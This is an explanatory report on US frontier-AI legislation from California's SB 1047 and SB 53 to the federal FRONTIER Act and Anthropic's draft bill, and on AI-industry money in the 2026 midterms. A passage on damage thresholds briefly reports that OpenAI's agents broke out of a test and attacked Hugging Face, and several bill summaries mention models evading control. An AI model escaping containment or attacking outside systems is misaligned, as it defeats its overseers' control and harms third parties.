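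Some amendments also answered complaints that were partly false. Y Combinator warned in a letter that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The earlier text threatened perjury charges only against developers who lied to the state about their models. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm, but the text required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. An article from Brookings found that possible misrepresentations of this kind had influenced the final amendment. A false claim can therefore win a concession even when, as here, anyone could check it against the bill.

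The concessions did not win over many opponents. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the bill's author for improving it but objected to its basic design. OpenAI sent its letter two days later. Opposition also grew in the state Senate, which had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May but approved the milder, amended version by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

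### What people outside the companies contributed

The most specific allegation of a safety failure came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI earlier in 2024. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early version of an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in breach of internal safety rules. In his view, SB 1047 would have prevented the release or led an employee to report it promptly.

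Neither OpenAI's letter nor Anthropic's two letters contain anything comparable. Anthropic came closest in August, when it wrote that some companies had no safety protocols, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. It did not name the companies. Its most informative disclosure was about the difficulty of applying its own framework.

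Employees also changed the bill. In June, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google published a letter on whistleblowing. They pointed out that existing law mainly protected people who reported illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were still legal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the letter at the top of its analysis and recommended stronger protection, which was added to the bill. Vox had recently reported that departing OpenAI staff had to promise not to criticise the company or they would lose stock options worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI has since dropped those terms for departing employees.

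The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about whistleblowers in their long letters to lawmakers. Anthropic wanted narrower whistleblower protection because it feared that broad rules would encourage leaks of company secrets. All four companies employ people who might report them, and none had an obvious commercial reason to ask for stronger protection, even though such protection could have exposed a rival's mistakes as well as its own.

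Academics offered judgements about the risks more than facts about particular companies, and they disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, and Lovely notes that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Ion Stoica of Berkeley, who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that Chinese open-source models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Li and Stoica's commercial ties make them less independent of the industry than their university posts suggest, though this does not make them wrong.

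Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) that public bodies, charities or groups of researchers might also train a model large enough for the bill to cover. The large developers had little reason to notice this problem.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model and would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not they involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He wrote that any rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

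The first objection had some basis. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing-power threshold, but the $100 million minimum training cost would have remained, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would not have been covered. Yet a governor worried about small models could have asked for a second bill to cover them, which the start-ups that welcomed his veto would have strongly opposed.

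Newsom did not name any company in his veto message. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that California did have a role in regulating these risks and that "a California-only approach may well be warranted". He also did not adopt Anthropic's view that the amended bill was workable and that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. He had already warned against excessive regulation in May, months before Anthropic's letter. There is no direct evidence that the split among the companies affected his decision. At most, Anthropic's hesitant letter may have made signing the bill easier to defend, but it was too weak to make a veto politically damaging.

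The companies' importance to California is a more likely influence on the veto. Kwon quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Newsom began his explanation of the veto by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This is close to what Lindblom meant by the privileged position of business, though it does not prove that Newsom vetoed the bill for fear of losing investment. He said he had signed over a dozen other AI bills in the previous thirty days, so he was willing to displease the industry on narrower questions. The threat to leave was weaker than it sounded, because SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California. Wiener also recalled that companies had made similar predictions about the state's 2018 privacy law,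 which did not drive them out.

### How far the companies really disagreed

The main evidence of a real division among developers is Anthropic's August letter. Google had warned that the bill would make California one of the worst places in the world to develop AI. Anthropic, which would have had to obey the same rules, told the governor that the burden was probably "feasible" for companies like itself. A legislator without technical staff could hardly have tested Google's claim, so it was useful to hear from a competitor that knew the work and disagreed. Rivalry therefore supplied some of the independent criticism that Lindblom hoped for.

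There is also a good case that the companies were arguing over details. The bill's official sponsors were advocacy groups, not AI companies. An Assembly committee listed Google's position as "oppose unless amended", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, while Anthropic's was "support if amended". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, a trade association that opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for some additions, such as linking liability to the quality of a company's protocol, but most of its requests would have reduced what the state could demand. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, praising it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

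The companies did disagree on an ordinary issue, whether California should turn voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. They disagreed much less about who should control the technology. Teri Olle, whose group Economic Security California co-sponsored the bill, raised the question of who should decide when she told Lovely that the people setting AI safety standards were so few that they could "fit in a minivan". The bill addressed that question cautiously, through its rule on uniform pricing and through CalCompute, a proposed public computing service that could have reduced researchers' dependence on a few cloud companies. The pricing rule was dropped after Anthropic asked for its removal, and CalCompute was reduced to a plan that the state would draw up only if it found the money. In their letters, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked for a stronger version of either measure, or proposed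 that the public should have a say in whether companies build more powerful models at all.

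## State and federal AI bills from SB 53 to the FRONTIER Act

A year after vetoing Scott Wiener's SB 1047, Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53. It required the largest developers to publish how they handled catastrophic risks and to follow what they had published, but it did not let the state keep a dangerous model off the market. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about the bill. By September 2026 both wanted binding national rules and differed mainly over how much the states could add to them.

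### California's second attempt

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (Ticong, 2025) notes that the law also protects whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than SB 1047 would have allowed.

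Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, arguing that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes. This argues against relying on rivalry, since it implies that competition reduces the information critics need. The bill would require little new from Anthropic, which already published most of what it demanded, but the same was broadly true of OpenAI and Google.

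The cost of compliance therefore poorly explains OpenAI's opposition. In August its head of global affairs wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had made equivalent commitments to the federal government or the European Union. The letter did not name SB 53. OpenAI seems to have objected to separate state rules as such, much as it had in 2024. Meta said the bill had room for improvement but called it a step towards balanced regulation.

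An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement in early September, days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Without auditors, the main people who could expose a developer for misreporting its tests were its own employees, because rivals cannot see one another's internal results. An expert group that Newsom convened after the 2024 veto had supported outside verification. Its leaders, who also had ties to the industry, included Fei-Fei Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic has since hired as chief global affairs officer.

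### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried publicly that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, although it mainly covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the bill close to SB 53. She signed it in December, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended version.

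They split more sharply over SB 3444, an Illinois bill of 2026. It would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harms, provided that they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The protection would have been worth as much to Anthropic as to OpenAI, so this is one of the better examples of a developer arguing against its own financial interest. (Anthropic may have expected some benefit to its reputation, but legislators still heard from a company that knew the industry and did not think it needed the protection.)

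Another Illinois bill, SB 315, requires large developers to undergo a third-party audit every year, a requirement California had dropped. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 813, under which independent organisations would verify developers' safety work, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection in court, which made outside checks more attractive to the companies.

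This agreement did not extend to a Massachusetts proposal that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI had moved far from its position on SB 53, but it still favored a less demanding rule. It told legislators to consider annual audits like those in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight".

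| Company | Bill | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Federal ten-year ban on state AI rules | Opposed | June 2025 |
| OpenAI | SB 53, California | Opposed; wanted federal or EU commitments to count instead | August 2025 |
| Anthropic | SB 53, California | Endorsed | September 2025 |
| Meta | SB 53, California | Approved with reservations | September 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Supported | December 2025 |
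| OpenAI | SB 3444, Illinois | Supported | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | SB 3444, Illinois | Opposed | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Supported | 2026 |
| OpenAI | SB 315, Illinois | Recommended its annual audits to Massachusetts | August 2026 |
| OpenAI and Google | Massachusetts evaluation proposal | Opposed | By September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Massachusetts evaluation proposal | Supported | By September 2026 |

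Rivalry probably did not cause this convergence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates a marked change in the policy debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Audits became easier to support once the danger was more visible. The developers' public quarrels over the state bills were about venue, liability and the frequency of checks, and revealed little about any company's mistakes.

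### The dispute over preemption

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in June and proposed a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

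The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists the vote among several defeats for the industry. Amodei's dissent may have helped, but governors, state attorneys general and state lawmakers had all opposed the ban, and senators had more reason to fear them than to fear one AI company.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said harmed start-ups. His charge follows the theory of raising rivals' costs. SB 53 gives it little support, because the law's main duties start at $500 million in revenue and so don't burden small competitors. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold in 2026 fits the charge better.

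The Trump administration also tried to stop state laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it considered a transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

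Three proposals for a federal law followed within about ten days in June 2026. OpenAI published one on 2 June, calling for "reverse federalism", which Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as writing recent and pending state laws into a federal one. Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required licensed auditors to inspect the largest developers every six months. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though not how people use them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

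*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the House draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to its preemption of state laws. The preemption also drew objections from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that the preemption made it worse than nothing.

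The third proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), argued that Congress should not override state law unless it enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, Congress should displace only state rules on the functions it had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks. Amodei wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency" to binding regulation, according to Quartz (2026).

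On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as a separate 74-page bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would override state law on the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The override is much narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

By September, large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits, according to Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. The two developers now agreed that companies should face some legal duties, the question that had divided them over SB 1047.

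Some of the bargaining took place in private. In the Senate, the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risks. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff comments on a text the public had not seen. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* reports, citing the news outlet Punchbowl's sources, that the senators were close to proposing a bill but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. This account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources. If it is right, one developer's objection stalled the agreement while outsiders could not judge the objection's merits.

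### Anthropic's draft beside the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own draft bill, and published the text. Anthropic confirmed the draft the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Much of the draft resembled the FRONTIER Act, and both contain several of the terms that attracted criticism.

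| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model acting alone; a model evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; a model evading control |
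| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Other federal bodies | Cannot stop a model on these grounds | Cannot suspend a model |
| Evaluators | Need a licence to assess the very largest developers | Register with the Commerce Department; no licence |
| Payment | Developers may pay auditors, but not according to the result | The same |
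| Federal rule-making | The Commerce Department sets minimum standards for safety frameworks | Almost none |
| State law | Overridden on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Overridden on the same subjects and, on critics' reading, on suspending models |

The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came from SB 53. The June House draft, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all copied it. It refers to harm a model might do, so the government would not have to wait for 50 people to die, but it would have to show that harm on this scale was foreseeable and close. A model that could plausibly kill 40 people, or do $900 million of damage, would fall outside both bills. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading developers have recently disclosed caused damage or deaths on the scale of the threshold.

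In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI policy in his newsletter, thezvi, complained that the incident would not have triggered anything under such a threshold. He was right that the threshold would make it hard to block a model after such an incident, but he overstated the problem with reporting. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whatever the damage, and Anthropic says its draft covers a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

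The two bills differ most on who can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. If an order arrives on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing on 10 March, the department has until 9 April to decide, and the order lapses on 15 April unless a final one has replaced it. An official chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing. Until there is a final order, courts can review the decision only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional.

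Anthropic had reason to worry about the emergency power. In June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension of that length could begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence. A company in Anthropic's position is well placed to contribute this information. Bullock accepted that someone who takes safety seriously might limit the emergency power if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

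But Anthropic's draft did much more than add a judge. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the Commerce Department would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would owe the department's findings no deference. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, but would not be told to consider the harm from refusing one. Anthropic had suggested a better compromise in its June framework, a provisional order that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. If Congress made the period short, this would stop a dangerous model at once and still give the developer court review within days.

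Developer-paid evaluators are a weakness in both bills. A company that chooses and pays its evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one, and an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if its fee does not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by licensing the organisations that assess the largest developers and letting the Commerce Department revoke their licences. But it also protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct, so victims could not hold them liable for carelessness. Anthropic's draft omitted the licence but, according to Bullock, gave auditors better access to information and kept them employed on a continuing basis.

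Anthropic's framework contained the strongest remedies for this problem. It had proposed exploring licences, paying evaluators from a common fund, and having government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Random assignment, which neither bill included, would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable evaluator.

Anthropic's proposals were stronger than the FRONTIER Act on which models to cover. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10²⁶ operations and lets the Commerce Department raise that number but not lower it. If better methods let someone build an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computing power, the department cannot bring it under the law. Anthropic's framework started at 10²⁵ operations, for developers with either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. Anthropic also foresaw a later threshold based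 on what a model can do.

A lower threshold would also bring in more of Anthropic's smaller competitors. A developer that earns $600 million a year from AI and spends $1.5 billion a year on research would need an independent evaluator under Anthropic's framework. Under the FRONTIER Act it would need a yearly compliance audit but not the tougher assessment by a licensed organisation, which applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Sacks, by then out of the White House, said that Anthropic's lower threshold could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to a Russian-language report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Companies of this size are hardly start-ups. He still had a better case than in 2025, though the safety argument for a lower threshold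 is sound whoever profits from it.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

The reaction among people who work on AI safety was mostly hostile. Mowshowitz collected much of it in thezvi within a day or so of the leak. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Bullock credited Anthropic with proposing a "pretty reasonable" safety bill when other developers had not, but he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key respects.

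Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, compared the draft with Anthropic's framework, which accepted preemption only in exchange for a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft was weaker than the framework, and Bores argued that its rules on internal use of models, reporting deadlines and the kinds of risk covered were also weaker than those in existing state laws. By Anthropic's own standard, the draft should not have overridden state law. This is the most damaging of the criticisms because it does not depend on any view of how dangerous AI is.

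Another inconsistency involved Anthropic's 2025 endorsement of SB 53, in which it wrote that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed. Bullock found rule-making "almost nonexistent" in the 2026 draft. Without the power to revise the rules, an agency would have to wait for Congress to pass another Act, and Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law since ChatGPT's release.

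Calvin also objected that the draft seemed to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model's development or use. At the time, eight states were suing OpenAI for an order to stop further testing of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. On Calvin's reading, a law like Anthropic's draft could have made such an order harder to obtain, which would have benefited every developer.

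Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. He said the draft translated the framework's ideas for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted in law. He promised to narrow the preemption and make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut a model down. The promise on evaluators went beyond the framework, which had named evaluator licensing as something Congress might take over. Cimino said the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that nobody could ever use the power, but he defended the court's role. He also promised to reconsider the damage threshold and propose ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

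Criticism from outsiders therefore changed Anthropic's stated position within two days. The critics were lawyers, advocates, a legislator and a newsletter writer, and they could respond because someone had given the text to a journalist. Wiener criticised the draft too. OpenAI could have embarrassed a competitor with a reputation for caution, but only by arguing that the Commerce Department needed more power to shut down models, including OpenAI's own. Google, Meta and xAI were in the same position. Rivals may have raised objections privately with congressional staff, but the public could not learn anything from those.

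Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill that would go much further than those developers backed, by banning superintelligence and pausing AI development. None of the bills that developers backed would have given the public a say in whether companies build such systems. Cimino wrote that Anthropic would explore ways for the government to adjust the pace of frontier development across the industry, following an essay by Amodei in September. That idea comes closer to a grand issue than anything else in these disputes, but the draft did not include it.

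### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This would preserve more state law than Anthropic's framework, which would have let a strong federal law displace state rules on the same function even if they were stricter. Democrats had won the House in the midterm elections, so opponents of preemption would soon have more votes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

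A federal floor would remove much of what the industry hoped to gain from a federal law. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, asked for a consistent national standard and warned that differing state rules burden small businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia would accept federal control of catastrophic risks that cross state lines but not broad preemption. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, apparently referring to the June House draft.

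Some state laws would be easy to compare with the federal floor. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, so its deadline would replace California's 15 days. If Massachusetts required an evaluation every four months, its rule would remain in force alongside a federal minimum of one every six months. But if the Massachusetts evaluators needed no licence and saw less of the developer's internal records, the state's checks would be more frequent but less thorough than the federal ones. A court or an agency would then have to decide which law protected people better.

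## AI company money in the 2026 midterm elections

The companies and investors arguing over preemption also tried to influence who would vote on it. In the November 2026 midterms, two political networks with AI industry money backed candidates for Congress. Leading the Future wanted light national rules that would replace state laws, and Public First wanted stricter safeguards. Supporters of regulation had about as much money as opponents, although business usually outspends its critics many times over.

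### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation, and supporting likely allies in both parties. In 2024, Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator and critic of cryptocurrency (Fortune, 2025).

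The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together with their firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI. The Leading the Future network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, one for Republicans, American Mission, and a related nonprofit, Build American AI.

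Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) that Meta had started its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation.

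Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for AI but opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development." Public First Action also wants a national framework. Anthropic (2026) listed the group's other priorities when it announced its first gift: disclosure by frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group would accept preemption of state laws only if Congress enacted stronger safeguards than the states had. The networks therefore disagreed about how strict the national rules should be and whether states could add to them.

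### Whose money it was

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future was personal. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had told staff in February that the company would not make such donations. According to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, he told CNN this was because OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending. Journalists nonetheless often treated the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026), for example, called OpenAI a "top political spender".

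OpenAI had closer ties to the network than this suggests. Lehane had advised on setting it up. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that people in AI policy circles believed he had also picked one of its two leaders, which neither organisation denied. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that no group in the network had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer may have been using the company's name to mean Brockman. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Build American AI, unlike a super PAC, does not have to name its donors.

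Anthropic did give company money, but it made both gifts on the condition that Public First Action not use them to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). This condition matters less if the recipient has other funds. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If it receives another $10 million for education only, it can move $10 million of its own from education to elections. Anthropic's gifts may therefore have paid for campaigning indirectly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

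By the end of June, Anthropic had contributed at most a quarter of the money Public First Action had raised. The group does not disclose its donors, although it campaigns for transparency. Carson has said that they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running in the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was far from leading a crowded field. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had boosted his campaign.

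Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in June 2026. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. Sledge, using federal records to late October, puts the combined total at $21.3 million. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, but the money may still have had an effect. Bores might have done worse without Public First's help. He might also have attracted much less attention and help if Leading the Future had ignored him.

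Leading the Future gained little in policy from his defeat. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and by October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, despite spending millions against the law's sponsor. The defeat did, however, keep out of Congress a candidate who had written a law on frontier models and knew the companies' objections to it.

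The attack may have been meant to frighten other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, argued that the network wanted to "intimidate" them into avoiding AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Pierson thought studies of votes miss this kind of influence. The attack also led some donors to give more to the other side. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending.

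### What the results can tell us

A few days after the November vote, with two races still uncalled, Bloomberg counted 41 winners among the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future had backed. Public First had backed 17, of whom ten won. The success rates, 85% and 59%, mostly reflect which races each network entered.

A group that backs 40 candidates with a 98% chance of winning each and eight with an even chance should expect about 43 winners out of 48, even if its money changes nothing. A group that backs 17 candidates with a 40% chance each should expect about seven winners without its help. If its help raises that to ten, it has changed about three results but still has a much lower win rate than the first group.

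Leading the Future's choices resembled the first group's. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to WIRED reporting that Stan cites. In its largest effort in a competitive race, two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Most Republicans whom either network helped in close races also lost. It was a very good year for Democrats, so these defeats are weak evidence about AI money too.

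A seat that is safe in November may still be hard to win in the primary. According to a New York Times analysis quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, many of the safe seats the networks spent on had fierce contests within a party. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, narrowly survived her primary with more than $1.6 million from a Public First group. If the money decided any seat, hers is a likely one. Leading the Future also concentrated on primaries because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

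Published totals for the spending differ widely, partly because they cover different groups, dates and kinds of spending.

| Total | What it covers | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $52.6 million | Both networks, safe seats only | Late September | Common Dreams, citing The New York Times |
| $28.4 million | Leading the Future and its affiliated PACs | 16 October | Hashim and Irwin |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | 29 October | Sledge |
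| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries only | 4 November | UA.News, citing TechCrunch |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | 5 November | Stan, citing Tech Influence Watch |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future | About 7 November | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First, by its own count | About 7 November | NDTV Profit |

Three weeks of late spending can't explain the gap between the two overall figures for Leading the Future. The higher figure probably includes costs other than campaigning for or against particular candidates. In June, the Tech Oversight Project put the network's fundraising at $75 million. The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so it had spent about $54 million. The $125 million that the network claimed to have raised by the end of 2025 seems to have included pledges.

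Influence is better judged by what the winners do in office, and the early signs are poor for Leading the Future. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI regulation. It also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog, disagreed, telling Scripps News (*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*) that the spending would bring results once the new Congress took office. To test this, researchers would have to compare members who received help with similar members who did not.

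### Dissent inside OpenAI

The most effective opposition to Brockman and his wife, Leading the Future's second-largest donors, came from his colleagues at OpenAI. One employee told Transformer that staff had pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to explain the company's relationship with the network. On 1 June, OpenAI published its statement distancing itself from the network. Ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

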